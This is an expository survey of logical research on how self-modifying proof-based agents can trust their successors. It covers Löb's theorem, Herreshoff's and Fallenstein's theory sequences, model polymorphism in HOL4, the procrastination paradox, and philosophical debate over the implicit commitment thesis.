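To see that W0 is consistent, suppose it proves something false. PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so the proof must use a false added axiom. An added axiom of W0 is false only if 0 doesn't code a contradiction in ZF and W1 proves something false. The same reasoning about W1 shows that 1 doesn't code a contradiction and that W2 proves something false. By induction, no number codes a contradiction, so ZF is consistent.

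We can formalize this argument in ZF, because ZF can define truth for sentences of arithmetic. ZF therefore proves that if W0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. If W0 were inconsistent, there would be a W0 proof of 0 = 1, so ZF could prove that W0 is inconsistent. ZF would then prove its own consistency and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, be inconsistent. So W0 is consistent as long as ZF is.

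The repair has the odd consequence that W0 proves ZF inconsistent. To see why, add the axiom "ZF is consistent" to every theory in the sequence. The condition about n then always holds, so the enlarged W(n) has the full soundness schema for the original W(n+1). If W(n+1) proved ZF inconsistent, then by the schema ZF would be inconsistent, contrary to the new axiom. The enlarged W(n) therefore proves that W(n+1) remains consistent when we add the axiom to it. PA can prove that this holds for every n, so the enlarged theories form the naive sequence again, which is inconsistent. Since W0 contradicts "ZF is consistent", it proves that ZF is inconsistent.

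W0 therefore proves of each particular number that it doesn't code a contradiction in ZF, and also proves that some number does. This doesn't make W0 inconsistent, but if ZF is consistent, an agent with this theory has a false belief that can affect what it does. For example, a machine that searches through the numbers for a contradiction in ZF and switches itself off when it finds one will run for ever, but the agent can prove that it will stop.

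The agent's proofs that something bad will never happen are still reliable. If a consistent theory containing PA proves that every number passes some mechanical test, then every number does pass, because the theory could prove any failure by calculation, and that would make it inconsistent. However, the agent's proofs that something good will eventually happen may be unreliable. Abram Demski's *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a report on discussions at a MIRI workshop, notes that agents of Herreshoff's design can put off their goal forever.

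A less drastic condition, about contradictions in PA instead of ZF, would not work. W0 proves that PA is consistent, because W1 contains PA and W0 has the soundness schema for W1. With PA in place of ZF, the argument above would make W0 also prove that PA is inconsistent, so W0 itself would be inconsistent.

A better option is to ask each theory to prove only that the next is consistent. Fallenstein's 2013 report is about sequences of this kind, whose theories can all be true. One such sequence uses a countdown. Let m be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, if there is one. The nth theory is PA plus the axiom that if m exists and is larger than n, then m − n consistency statements are true: PA is consistent, PA with that statement added is consistent, and so on. In that case the next theory needs one fewer of these statements, and the nth theory proves it consistent.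 If m doesn't exist, ZF is consistent, which is enough to show that the next theory is too. If ZF is in fact consistent, the axiom is true for every n because its condition is never met.

These theories prove nothing false, but they give an agent less reason to trust its successor. The consistency of the successor's theory lets the agent infer only that the successor's "never" conclusions are true.

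### An unknown number of steps

Fallenstein's forum post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012) develops the other construction for a game. Professor Quirrell, a character in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, shows a player the source code of a program. The player, who starts with a score of 1, can take the winnings and stop, double the score and continue, or self-destruct and lose everything. Each time someone doubles, Quirrell shows another program, and the program from the previous round makes the choice. Quirrell wants someone to self-destruct, so doubling is safe only if the program shown won't self-destruct and will double only on programs that are safe in the same way.

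With the series of weakening theories, the doubling soon stops. If the player accepts a program that uses T+7, that program will accept one that uses T+6, and so on. The score is 256 by the time a program that uses T takes control.

A program could keep doubling if it compared source code and accepted exact copies of itself. In the comments below the post, Yudkowsky objected that such a program treats changing itself as a special case, so it wouldn't give the same treatment to a copy it built out of transistors somewhere else. Another commenter pointed out that a program can accept successors too slow for it to simulate by proving that they are equivalent to itself. This answers the worry about prediction but not Yudkowsky's objection.

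Fallenstein wanted a program that could approve indefinitely many variants of itself by general reasoning. The idea was to add a symbol κ to the language of PA. It stands for some whole number, but the axioms don't settle which. Call the resulting theory Tκ. Besides the axioms of PA, it has the following axiom for every φ:

"if κ > 0, and φ is provable in Tκ, then φ with κ replaced by κ − 1".

If φ is "this program is safe for κ steps", the axiom lets one conclude that the program is safe for κ − 1 steps. Fallenstein called the approach parametric polymorphism, after the programming language feature that lets one piece of code work with many types of data. Similarly, one proof here works for many values of κ.

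The first post's proof contained a mistake. A follow-up, *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* (2012), introduced the axiom above but didn't allow φ to contain a variable. That was too weak, because the program needs the statement that, for every p, if Tκ proves that p is safe for κ steps, then p is safe for κ − 1 steps. A later version allowed the variable.

Although Tκ refers to its own proofs, Löb's theorem doesn't make it inconsistent, because all its axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. This can be shown by induction. If κ is 0, the added axioms are true because their premise "κ > 0" is false. Now suppose that everything Tκ proves is true when κ is n, and that Tκ proves φ. When κ is n + 1, κ − 1 is n, so replacing κ by κ − 1 in φ gives a true sentence, as the axiom requires.

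Löb's theorem would apply if Tκ proved □φ → φ. For a φ that doesn't contain κ, Tκ proves only that if κ > 0, then □φ → φ. It can't prove κ > 0, because κ may be 0.

A program is safe for n steps if no chain of accepted programs starting from it can lead to self-destruction within n moves. Fallenstein's agent doubles if it finds a proof in Tκ that the next program is safe for κ steps. It can approve a copy of itself by the following argument in Tκ. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the copy's code rules out self-destruction on its own move. The copy hands control only to programs that Tκ proves safe for κ steps, and by the axiom these are safe for κ − 1 steps. Counting its own move, the copy is therefore safe for κ steps.

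Let κ be 2, and suppose that agent A is considering B, which would later consider C, which would later consider D. All four have the same design. A's proof covers B's move directly. It also covers C's move, because B accepts C only with a proof that C is safe for κ steps, and the axiom lets A conclude from this that C is safe for one step. It doesn't cover D's move. But when B considers C, it can use the same proof, which now covers the moves of C and D. The guarantee therefore stays two moves long as control passes down the chain. Since the theorems of Tκ are also true when κ is 1,000 or any other number, no agent in the chain ever self-destructs.

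People who accept the induction can draw this last conclusion, but the agent can't. It reasons as if the future it had to care about might end after some unknown finite number of steps, possibly 0. A designer can't fix this by adding "κ > 0" to the agent's theory, because the enlarged theory would prove its own soundness schema for every sentence without κ, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. A designer could add "κ = 12" to a separate theory for checking the agent's work. This theory proves that Tκ is consistent, but doesn't prove its own consistency.

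Tκ also proves no theorems of ordinary arithmetic beyond those of PA. If we replace κ by 0 throughout a proof in Tκ, each added axiom becomes an implication that PA can prove because its premise is false. A conclusion that doesn't mention κ stays the same, so PA proves it too. An agent with Tκ therefore can't approve the machine that switches itself off when a Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Every agent in Herreshoff's sequence can, since each theory in the sequence yields the uniform schema for PA. A designer who wants Tκ to prove more can build it on a sound theory stronger than PA.

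Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented both constructions as technical successes, not as sets of beliefs for a real agent. It is unclear what an agent would take κ to be.

### Changing the acceptance rule

Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* keeps the same theory but changes what the agent has to prove about its successor. In the chocolate problem, a program is good in the ordinary sense if it and all its later successors accept chocolate. A program that accepts whatever T proves good in this sense can't accept itself.

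Payor's alternative definition, written G, is:

G(X) if and only if X accepts chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, □G(Y).

Payor's program, P, accepts chocolate, and it accepts Y exactly when □G(Y). It accepts itself because the second half of the definition becomes "for every Y, if □G(Y), then □G(Y)" when P replaces X.

The definition is circular, but G appears on the right only inside a provability box, so the diagonal lemma supplies a formula that fits. Suppose G and H both fit. If T proves that they are equivalent, then □G(Y) and □H(Y) are equivalent for every Y, so G and H really are equivalent. T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that G and H are equivalent. A commenter had worried that many different formulas might fit, in which case P might reject a program built around another of them, but later withdrew the objection.

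Löb's theorem also helps to show that P accepts every program that T proves good in the ordinary sense. P even accepts the original program, which couldn't accept itself. Conversely, G(X) implies that X is good in the ordinary sense only if T is sound. Each successor in a chain comes with a proof that it satisfies G, but we need the soundness of T to conclude that it does satisfy G and that the chain can continue. P never takes this step, so the people who run it have to trust T themselves.

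The definition would fail if it instead counted an act as acceptable when the act was safe or when T proved it acceptable. T would then prove, directly from the definition, that if an act is provably acceptable, it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T would prove every act acceptable, including unsafe ones. Payor's definition makes provable goodness an extra requirement on the successors, so a program that refuses chocolate can't qualify through provable goodness alone.

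Payor suspects that the original difficulty comes from using a proof of fixed length to show that proofs of any length can be trusted. P avoids this because each new successor comes with its own proof, which may be longer than the last. Payor admits he can't clearly explain why this helps. He also points out that the method requires an extra provability box just before the successor's own search for a proof, which may not be possible in a less tidy setting.

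### Copies, notebooks and the four requirements

All three constructions get past the original obstacle, but none fully meets Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's four requirements.

| Requirement | Herreshoff's sequence | Fallenstein's Tκ | Payor's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite tiling | Yes, if each agent moves to the next theory | Yes, with one theory, though each agent proves safety for only κ steps | Yes, in the chocolate problem |
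| Coherent quantified belief | Only for what the next theory proves | Only if κ > 0, and with κ reduced by 1 | No |
| Reflective trust | No | Only if κ > 0, and with κ reduced by 1 | No |
| Naturalistic trust | Only in reasoners that use the next theory | In a copy's later decisions, but not its current one | Only when choosing successors |

The entries for reflective and naturalistic trust are the weakest, and *Vingean Reflection* illustrates this with some simple situations. In one, an agent faces a decision that would take a lot of computation, and it sees an exact copy of itself choose an act in the same situation. The agent can prove that the copy acts only on proofs of safety, so it should be able to save time by choosing the same act. An agent of Herreshoff's design can't, because the copy uses the agent's own theory and not the next one. An agent with Tκ can't either, because it needs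 an act that is safe for κ steps and the copy's proof guarantees safety for only κ − 1.

A commenter doubted that agents should imitate their copies at all. Suppose a reliable predictor tells an agent which act the agent is about to perform. The agent knows that it performs only safe acts, so it concludes that this one is safe and performs it. The act could be anything, because nobody checked it. Demski responded by requiring that the copy reach its decision without imitating anyone, or at least that any chain of imitation end with an agent that did the reasoning itself.

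An agent can have a similar problem with its own notes. An agent that is short of memory proves a difficult result, writes it in a notebook and finds it there a week later. It can infer that it once proved the result, but not that the result is true. Weaver suggests that an agent may act on □A, □□A and so on as if it had proved A. This solves the notebook problem but not the problem of the copy, because the agent knows that the copy proved A with some number of boxes in front of it, but can't tell how many.

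Demski also considers an agent that examines its own code and decides whether to keep running. Many proof-based agents with strict safety rules would shut themselves down, since they can't prove they will be safe in future. An agent of Herreshoff's design can avoid this by rewriting itself to use the next theory, but it must do so every time it examines its code. Fallenstein's approach, later called model polymorphism, lets the agent carry on unchanged. Yudkowsky thought it passed this test only on a technicality. The agent trusts its later self because that self has one fewer step to account for. It therefore still needs its successor to differ from it, and the passage of time provides the difference.

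## What goes wrong when an agent trusts its successors too readily?

Suppose an agent's only goal is that someone should press a certain button, and it doesn't matter when. At each time step the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step, with the same program. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe how the agent could reason:

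- If I wait, then at the next step I will either press the button or have an argument that someone will press it later.
- Either way, someone will press the button.
- So I can wait.

The same reasoning holds at every later step, so the agent waits forever. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Unlike the proof-based agents in the earlier sections, which rejected harmless successors, this agent relies on successors that never act.

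### The step that allows it

In the formal version, the agent's default act is to press the button, which is worth 1. It does something else only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's next choice is worth.

The agent reads its own code and sees that at the next step it will either press or wait. Pressing is worth 1, and the agent will wait only if it has proved in its theory T that waiting is worth at least 1. If that proof can be trusted, the next step is worth at least 1 either way. The agent concludes that waiting now is as good as pressing now, so it waits.

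The conclusion depends on moving from "T proves that waiting is worth at least 1" to "waiting is worth at least 1", which is an instance of the soundness schema for T. A theory that includes its own soundness schema is inconsistent, so an agent with such a theory could justify any act. If T is ZFC, the standard set theory ZF with the axiom of choice, the agent can't take this step, so it finds no proof that waiting is good enough and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox.

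An agent that starts with T+7, and whose later selves use T+6, T+5 and so on down to T, can put off pressing the button seven times. The agent that uses T has no weaker theory for a successor to use, so it presses the button itself.

More generally, agents can't wait forever if each one waits only when a sound theory proves that a later agent will press the button. A sound theory proves only true statements, so a later agent will press it. Agents that do wait forever must therefore be relying on a false theorem.

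### A false theorem in every theory

Herreshoff's sequence, in which each theory has the soundness schema for the next, is consistent but still allows the paradox. The reason applies to any infinite sequence of this kind, T0, T1, T2 and so on, whose theories contain PA and follow a pattern that arithmetic can describe. Agent n uses Tn and waits exactly when Tn proves the sentence F(n), "some agent after agent n presses the button". The following argument works inside Tn.

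1. If agent n+1 presses the button, F(n) is true.
2. If agent n+1 waits, then T(n+1) proves F(n+1).
3. By the soundness schema for T(n+1), F(n+1) is true. So some agent after agent n+1 presses, and again F(n) is true.

Tn therefore proves F(n), so agent n waits. This holds for every n, so no agent ever presses the button, and each theory has proved something false.

In a 2013 note, Yudkowsky credits this result, the Procrastination Theorem, to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. By the theorem, theories in such a sequence have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "infinite" elements besides the ordinary whole numbers. T0 proves that some agent presses, but for any particular agent it can also prove by calculation that this agent waits. In T0's models, the agent that presses is numbered by one of the infinite elements and comes after all the ordinary agents.

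Limiting the agent's trust in its successor doesn't necessarily help. Step 3 uses the soundness schema only for sentences saying that someone will eventually press the button, so an agent that trusted its successor about nothing else would still procrastinate. Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't necessarily help either. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues has almost the same problem.

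The paradox can harm real agents, even though none has infinitely many successors, because the reasoning only requires them to expect that there will always be another step. If the agents know which step is the last, the final agent can't pass the task on, so it presses the button. But if they always expect another step and their world ends unexpectedly after a thousand, they will have waited at every step and never pressed it.

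### Trusting only "never"

Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a repair that he and Christiano worked out. It keeps Herreshoff's condition but replaces soundness with consistency. Tn is now PA with the single axiom

"if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T(n+1) is consistent".

If ZFC is consistent, each theory can verify the condition for its own n and so prove that the next theory is consistent. If ZFC had a contradiction, the theories would amount to the countdown from the previous section, and ZFC can prove that every theory in the countdown is consistent. T0 is therefore consistent as long as ZFC is, by the same argument as for Herreshoff's sequence. T1, T2 and the rest are then consistent too, because each theory proves the next one consistent and could also verify any contradiction in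 it, which would make the first theory inconsistent as well.

The theories are also sound, because each added axiom states at most that the next theory is consistent, which is true. Herreshoff's axioms state that the next theory is sound, which can be false even when every theory in the sequence is consistent.

As the previous section explained, knowing that T(n+1) is consistent lets agent n trust only its successor's "never" conclusions. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world", provided that a computation of limited length can determine whether the world has survived up to a given time. But no finite calculation can disprove the claim that someone will eventually press the button, because however long the agents have waited, the next one might still press it. This blocks step 3 of the argument. Since the theories are sound, some agent does press the button.

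Each theory in this sequence proves everything that the next one proves, and more, so each agent is somewhat weaker than the one before. But logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and ordinals can't decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that all of them have the same ordinal as PA.

Fallenstein and Soares extend this approach to agents with other goals by discounting the future. Suppose the score for the first step has weight 1/2, the next 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and the agent scores 1 at every step from the moment someone presses the button. Pressing at once gives a total of 1, while waiting one step gives at most 1/2. One plan's total is at least as high as another's exactly when the first plan never reaches a step after which its total would be lower even with the highest possible score at every later step.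 This is a claim that something never happens, so an agent can trust its successor's proof of it. However, the discounted agent no longer has the original goal, for which pressing the button in a million years is as good as pressing it today.

### Trust that runs out

Under Fallenstein's theory Tκ, the agent presses the button even though its goal is unchanged. It can rely on its successor's proof only if the unknown number κ is greater than 0, and it can't prove that it is. If κ is 0, the agent has no reason to believe that a later agent will press the button. It therefore can't prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button itself.

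Fallenstein and Soares's 2015 report on Vingean reflection describes the approach, calling it model polymorphism. The 2014 paper gives only the chain of weaker theories and the discounted version of the descending sequence. Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* explains the method using the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version.

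A simple safeguard would require a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and a check that the code for replacing versions hasn't changed. This is too restrictive if later versions may also need to improve that code. The system then needs a proof that the new version and all the versions that might follow it are safe.

Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it leads to, behave safely for t updates. Let A(t) be an assumption that gets stronger as t increases. The system installs v only if it receives a proof of

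"for every t, if A(t), then Safe(t, v)".

Here t is an ordinary variable that ranges over the whole numbers, so nobody has to say what the number κ stands for. Fallenstein and Kumar prove that if such a proof exists, then for every t, A(t+1) implies Safe(t, v). Relying on someone else's proof therefore requires the next stronger assumption.

The first version, v0, can meet the standard that it sets for its successors:

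- For t = 0, its designers check directly that it behaves safely before any update.
- For t + 1 updates, assume A(t+1). Any version v that v0 installs comes with a proof of the required kind. Given A(t+1), it follows that v is safe for t updates. Counting the update that installed v, v0 is safe for t + 1.

The assumption needed goes up by one and the number of updates left to account for goes down by one, so the changes cancel out. A later version can use the same argument, even if it has new code for replacing itself.

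For the button, the standard is "for every t, if A(t), then someone presses within t updates". When t = 0, this requires the current version to press before handing over. A version that waits fails this case, however reliable its successors are. The agent can't assume that t is large, because the proof has to cover every t.

### Building it in a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented this in the proof assistant HOL4, a program that helps people write formal proofs in higher-order logic (HOL) and checks every step. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that few people had tried to model a verification system inside itself, and that theory alone might give the wrong idea of where the engineering difficulties lie.

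The work involves two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic in which HOL4 proves theorems, and inner HOL is a description of that logic that HOL4 can prove theorems about. For example, outer HOL has a function that takes each number to the next, while inner HOL has only a string of symbols naming it.

Kumar and others had already proved in HOL4 that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL, meaning every interpretation of its symbols that fits the axioms. This isn't enough for an agent that wants to know about the actual world, because a model might give the symbols unintended meanings. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore wrote a program that builds a model in which the inner symbols mean the same as the outer ones. It works up from the smallest parts of each sentence to the whole, proving at each stage that the two meanings agree. This gives a theorem of the form "if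 inner HOL proves φ, then φ". The program can produce such a theorem even for a false φ, since the theorem doesn't imply that φ is provable. The automation took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proofs.

MIRI reports that the most important unexpected difficulty came from polymorphism, a feature of HOL that allows the same symbol to apply to many types of object. An equality symbol, for instance, may compare two numbers or two lists. The program has to distinguish the instances and give each its own meaning in the model.

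By Gödel's second theorem, HOL can't prove itself consistent, so the implementation needs an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size larger than that of the set of whole numbers. Taking all the subsets of a smaller set never produces a set this large, and neither does combining smaller sets if there are fewer than this many of them. One can use a collection of this size to build a model of set theory, and use that to build a model of inner HOL.

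Assuming one inaccessible cardinal is enough for an agent to trust proofs in ordinary HOL. But those proofs can't assume that an inaccessible cardinal exists, so the agent can take this step only once. If the inner proofs assume n inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last, the outer logic must assume n + 1. A(t) is the assumption that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, the smallest of them larger than HOL's basic infinite collection of objects. For the conclusion to hold for every t, A(t) must hold for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that it does in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal so large that the number of inaccessible cardinals below it is as large as the cardinal itself.

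Fallenstein's descending sequence needs a far weaker assumption than the existence of Mahlo cardinals, which set theorists often assume. In return, the agent can trust its successor about almost any statement, including claims that something will eventually happen, but only with the next stronger assumption. Milawa, another theorem prover, can replace its entire proof checker without such a hierarchy. It accepts a new checker given a proof that the old one could already prove everything the new one can, so the new checker may be faster but can't prove anything new.

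Fallenstein and Kumar built the reasoning tools but not a self-modifying system. MIRI described the next goal as simple agents that reason this way.

### Why both solutions seemed inadequate

By the summer of 2015, researchers had two designs that avoided both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox: model polymorphism and the consistency version of the descending sequence. But they didn't regard either as the final answer. Demski's workshop report, *Vingean Reflection*, says that they hadn't explained clearly enough what was missing. The two standard test problems no longer helped, because both designs passed them.

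Demski therefore collected harder tests, including ones involving a copy that has already made the same decision, a notebook of old results, and an agent that examines its own code. The designs have trouble with the first two because an agent can trust only reasoners at a later stage than its own. The copy is at the same stage, and the notebook's author was at an earlier one.

The commenter who objected to imitating copies still thought model polymorphism was on the right track. For every decision, the commenter wanted some version of the agent to do the checking itself instead of passing the task on like the agents with the button.

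Demski also wanted the research to move beyond pure logic to more complicated decision problems. Both designs specify which proofs an agent may rely on, but give little guidance on choosing between acts with uncertain results. Demski later studied that problem in *Understanding Trust* for agents that maximise expected utility.

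## Does accepting a theory justify believing it sound?

Several of the repairs so far leave the last step of the argument to people. For example, the chocolate program is a winner if PA is sound. People believe that PA is sound, but the program can't prove it. Philosophers of mathematics disagree about what justifies this belief. If accepting a theory is enough to justify believing it sound, an agent that accepts T might also be justified in believing T sound.

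### The implicit commitment thesis

Feferman held that accepting a theory involves implicitly accepting its soundness, a view philosophers now call the implicit commitment thesis. The thesis is appealing because it would be odd to accept every axiom and rule of PA and then refuse to accept whatever PA proves. But this oddness is a weak reason to believe that PA is sound, which PA can't prove.

*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) gives a more careful argument that anyone mathematically certain of T's axioms is also mathematically certain of □φ → φ. Brauer calls people mathematically certain of a claim if they have no mathematical reason to doubt it. (Philosophical worries about whether numbers exist don't count.) A reason to doubt □φ → φ would require a plausible scenario in which T proves φ and φ is false. Since proofs lead from truths only to truths, at least one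 of T's axioms would be false in that scenario. The scenario is therefore implausible to someone who has no reason to doubt the axioms.

Brauer shows that the argument can do without the word "true". It then has two premises. The first is that you are certain that if φ is provable from the axioms, then φ holds if the axioms do. The second is that if you are certain of A and of "if A, then B", you are certain of B. The argument depends mostly on the first premise, which amounts to the soundness of logic. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, argues against another defence of the thesis that soundness needs a proof, because logicians have made bad mistakes even in writing down the rules of logic, and that stating soundness in full requires a notion of truth that T lacks. The same objection applies here.

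The argument also applies only to certainty, because it assumes that justification passes from axioms to whatever they prove. If so, nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory, because they would also be justified in believing that 0 = 1. Brauer accepts that only a very strong kind of justification works like this. People can have good reasons to believe inconsistent axioms, as Gottlob Frege did until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms of his logic led to a contradiction.

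Brauer also concludes that people who are certain that T is sound are certain of more than T proves. Suppose you were certain that T proves exactly the sentences you are certain of. You would then be certain that T is consistent, so T would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. An agent whose beliefs are by definition the theorems of T therefore can't also believe that T is sound. The thesis may give the agent's designers a reason to use T+1 instead, but it then applies to T+1 as well.

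### Positions that stop at T

In 2015 the philosopher Walter Dean objected that some views of arithmetic justify one theory and nothing beyond it. He called such a theory epistemically stable and gave two examples.

William Tait's version of finitism allows only what we can construct from the idea of a finite sequence. Tait argued that this justifies exactly the theorems of primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA. Daniel Isaacson's view is that PA proves exactly those arithmetical truths that we can see directly from our grasp of the whole numbers. On this view, to see that PA is consistent we also have to recognise that a certain complicated sentence about numbers is about proofs as well.

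Brauer replies that Tait's finitists lack the general notion of a function, so they can accept each axiom of primitive recursive arithmetic but can't grasp the theory as a whole. They therefore can't be committed to its soundness. Brauer does concede to Isaacson that a creature might understand numbers well enough to accept PA without having the concept of a proof, and so restricts the thesis to creatures that have that concept. The restriction wouldn't exclude A1, which has to understand that A0 acts only on proofs.

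Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, try to make the thesis compatible with Dean's examples. They argue that everyone who accepts T is committed to a fixed core of basic principles about truth for the sentences of T, and that any further commitments depend on why they accept T. The core yields no new theorems of arithmetic, so finitists and followers of Isaacson can accept it. But it does not help A1, because each instance of the soundness schema that A1 is missing would be a new theorem of arithmetic.

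### From every proof to all proofs

Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai derive the stronger commitment from two modest-looking principles, which they review in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*:

- Invariance: if there is a quick mechanical way to turn any proof in T into a proof of the same sentence in T′, and a very weak theory can verify that it works, then accepting T′ brings all the commitments of accepting T.
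- Reflection: if a very weak theory can verify that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then accepting T brings a commitment to "φ(n) for every n".

The proof starts from a fact in the first section. For each particular number p, T proves "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". A very weak theory can prove that T does this for every p. Let T′ be T with all these sentences added as axioms. By the second principle, accepting T′ commits you to the general claim that, for every p, if p codes a proof of φ, then φ, which is □φ → φ. But T′ proves nothing that T doesn't, and proofs in T′ are easy to turn into proofs in T. By the first principle, accepting T therefore commits you to □φ → φ too. If φ contains a variable, the argument gives the uniform version of the schema.

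Neither principle does this alone. Someone could satisfy the first with no commitments beyond T. For theories such as PA, whose axioms follow fixed patterns, someone could satisfy the second without accepting any new theorems of arithmetic. Defenders of Dean's view must therefore reject at least one. They could reasonably say that the second is plausible only for axioms we accept for a common reason. T′ lists its new axioms together, but we can prove most of them in T just by checking that p doesn't code a proof of φ.

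The principles also apply to theories that nobody should accept, such as PA with the extra axiom □⊥, which is consistent if PA is but proves its own inconsistency. Anyone who accepted this theory and became committed to its soundness would be committed to a contradiction. Halbach considers the objection that the thesis therefore rules out reasonable theories. He doesn't restrict the thesis to consistent or sound theories, because people must be able to tell whether it applies to them. So checking a theory for consistency isn't enough, since a consistent theory may still contradict what accepting it commits us to.

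### The thesis advisor's theorem

Believing that T is sound doesn't settle when to rely on another reasoner. Fallenstein illustrates this with a parable in *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013). A young mathematician mentions a surprising theorem, and you ask her for the proof. She doesn't have one, but she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor, and she has checked carefully that her advisor reasons exactly as she does and never states a theorem without being convinced of it. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, who heard it from his, and so on through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has checked the reasoning of the person before, but nobody has ever proved the theorem.

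Relying on the advisor would be fine if she had a proof, but she may be convinced only because someone else was. The chain resembles the one in which each agent relied on a later agent to press the button, except that here each person relies on someone earlier.

Fallenstein used the story to defend a limitation of Weaver's simpler rule, which lets an agent act on □A, □□A and so on. The agent still can't act on a copy's conclusion A, because it can't tell how many boxes belong in front of A. Fallenstein and Yudkowsky first saw this as a defect, since the agent refuses to trust a reasoner just like itself. The story suggests that the refusal is reasonable. If T is sound and the number of boxes is an ordinary whole number, A is true. But T can't rule out that the "number" is one of the infinite elements from the unintended interpretations of arithmetic, in which case the chain of reports might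 never lead back to a proof.

If you know that a reasoner you trust has a proof of φ in T, and you believe T is sound, you should act on φ. If you know only that the reasoner accepts φ by the standards you use for accepting other people's word, you should first ask where the chain of acceptance begins.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's main proposal, the predicate "is assertible" for perfectly justified sentences, avoids counting boxes. Its axioms include the following:

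- If A, then A is assertible.
- If "if A, then B" and A are both assertible, then B is assertible.
- "A(n) for every n" is assertible exactly when A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all assertible.

Weaver leaves out the principle that if A is assertible, then A, because accepting it would mean accepting that every justification is sound, including justifications that rely on the principle itself. He also doesn't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

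Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L is true, then L is not assertible, but by the first axiom it is assertible, which is a contradiction. So L is false, which means that L is assertible. If we could infer L from "L is assertible", L would be true as well as false. Without that inference, the reasoning stops at "L is false" and no contradiction follows.

The theory can now prove that all its theorems are assertible. One axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible, and this axiom is itself assertible because it holds. The rules of proof preserve assertibility, so every theorem is assertible, by induction on the length of its proof. This is the argument for PA's soundness from the first section, with "assertible" in place of "true". PA has no predicate for truth, but Weaver's theory has one for assertibility, and its induction covers sentences that use it.

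The result is weaker than it sounds because, as Weaver observes, if the original theory is consistent, we can satisfy all the new axioms by counting every sentence as assertible, including 0 = 1. An agent that knows all its theorems are assertible therefore can't conclude from this alone that any of them is true. The practical effect comes from a separate rule, which lets the agent act on "A is assertible" wherever it could act on A. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the new one never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible. Consistency isn't enough for this. If the original theory is PA with the axiom □⊥, the new theory proves that 0 = 1 is provable and therefore assertible, and the agent could justify any act. The agent's designers therefore still have to believe that the original theory is sound.

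Delegation is harder than accepting one theorem, since A1 must approve all of A0's judgements in advance. Weaver's construction for delegation uses a decreasing sequence of numbers κ1, κ2, κ3 and so on. The first agent may act if it proves that the act makes the goal assertible κ1 times over. (For κ1 = 2, this means it is assertible that it is assertible that the agent achieves the goal.) The second agent needs the same proof with κ2 in place of κ1, and so on.

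The first agent can then reason that the second will act only if the theory proves that doing so makes the goal assertible κ2 times over. Whatever the theory proves is assertible, so the goal is assertible once more than that, or κ1 times over. This allows the first agent to hand over control, provided it also proves that the second agent will do something.

The κs can't all be ordinary whole numbers, because they would have to decrease forever. The theory is still consistent, because each proof mentions only finitely many of them. Weaver suggests thinking of κ1 as some unspecified, very large number. But the first agent still hasn't proved that anyone will achieve the goal. The construction allows each agent to merely activate the next, so they could put off the goal forever, like the agents with the button.

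### Theories that prove their own consistency

Another approach, which Dan Willard developed from the 1990s onwards, is to weaken arithmetic until a theory can prove its own consistency. None of his theories proves that every two numbers have a product. Some prove that every two numbers have a sum, and these can confirm any particular product, such as 3 × 5 = 15. Others don't even prove that every number has a successor. Willard used self-reference to add an axiom stating that the theory, including this axiom, proves no contradiction.

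Adding such an axiom to PA would make PA inconsistent. In Willard's theories, the usual argument for this fails at D2, the condition that lets T combine a proof of φ → ψ with a proof of φ. Combining proofs means writing one after the other, and *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* explains that this makes their codes grow about as fast as multiplication does. For instance, writing 567 after 1,234 gives 1,234,567, which is 1,234 × 1,000 + 567. A theory that can't prove that products always exist can't prove that the combined proof always has a code. D3 needs even larger codes. The proof of Löb's theorem uses both conditions, so it also fails in these theories.

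Theories of this kind can't be made much stronger. Robert Solovay, building on work by Pavel Pudlák, showed that a consistent theory with some basic laws of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense if it proves that every number has a successor. Willard's theories that prove every two numbers have a sum therefore state their own consistency for a narrower kind of proof, the semantic tableau, which doesn't allow lemmas. Every theorem also has a tableau proof, but that proof may be enormously longer, and these theories can't prove that it always exists.

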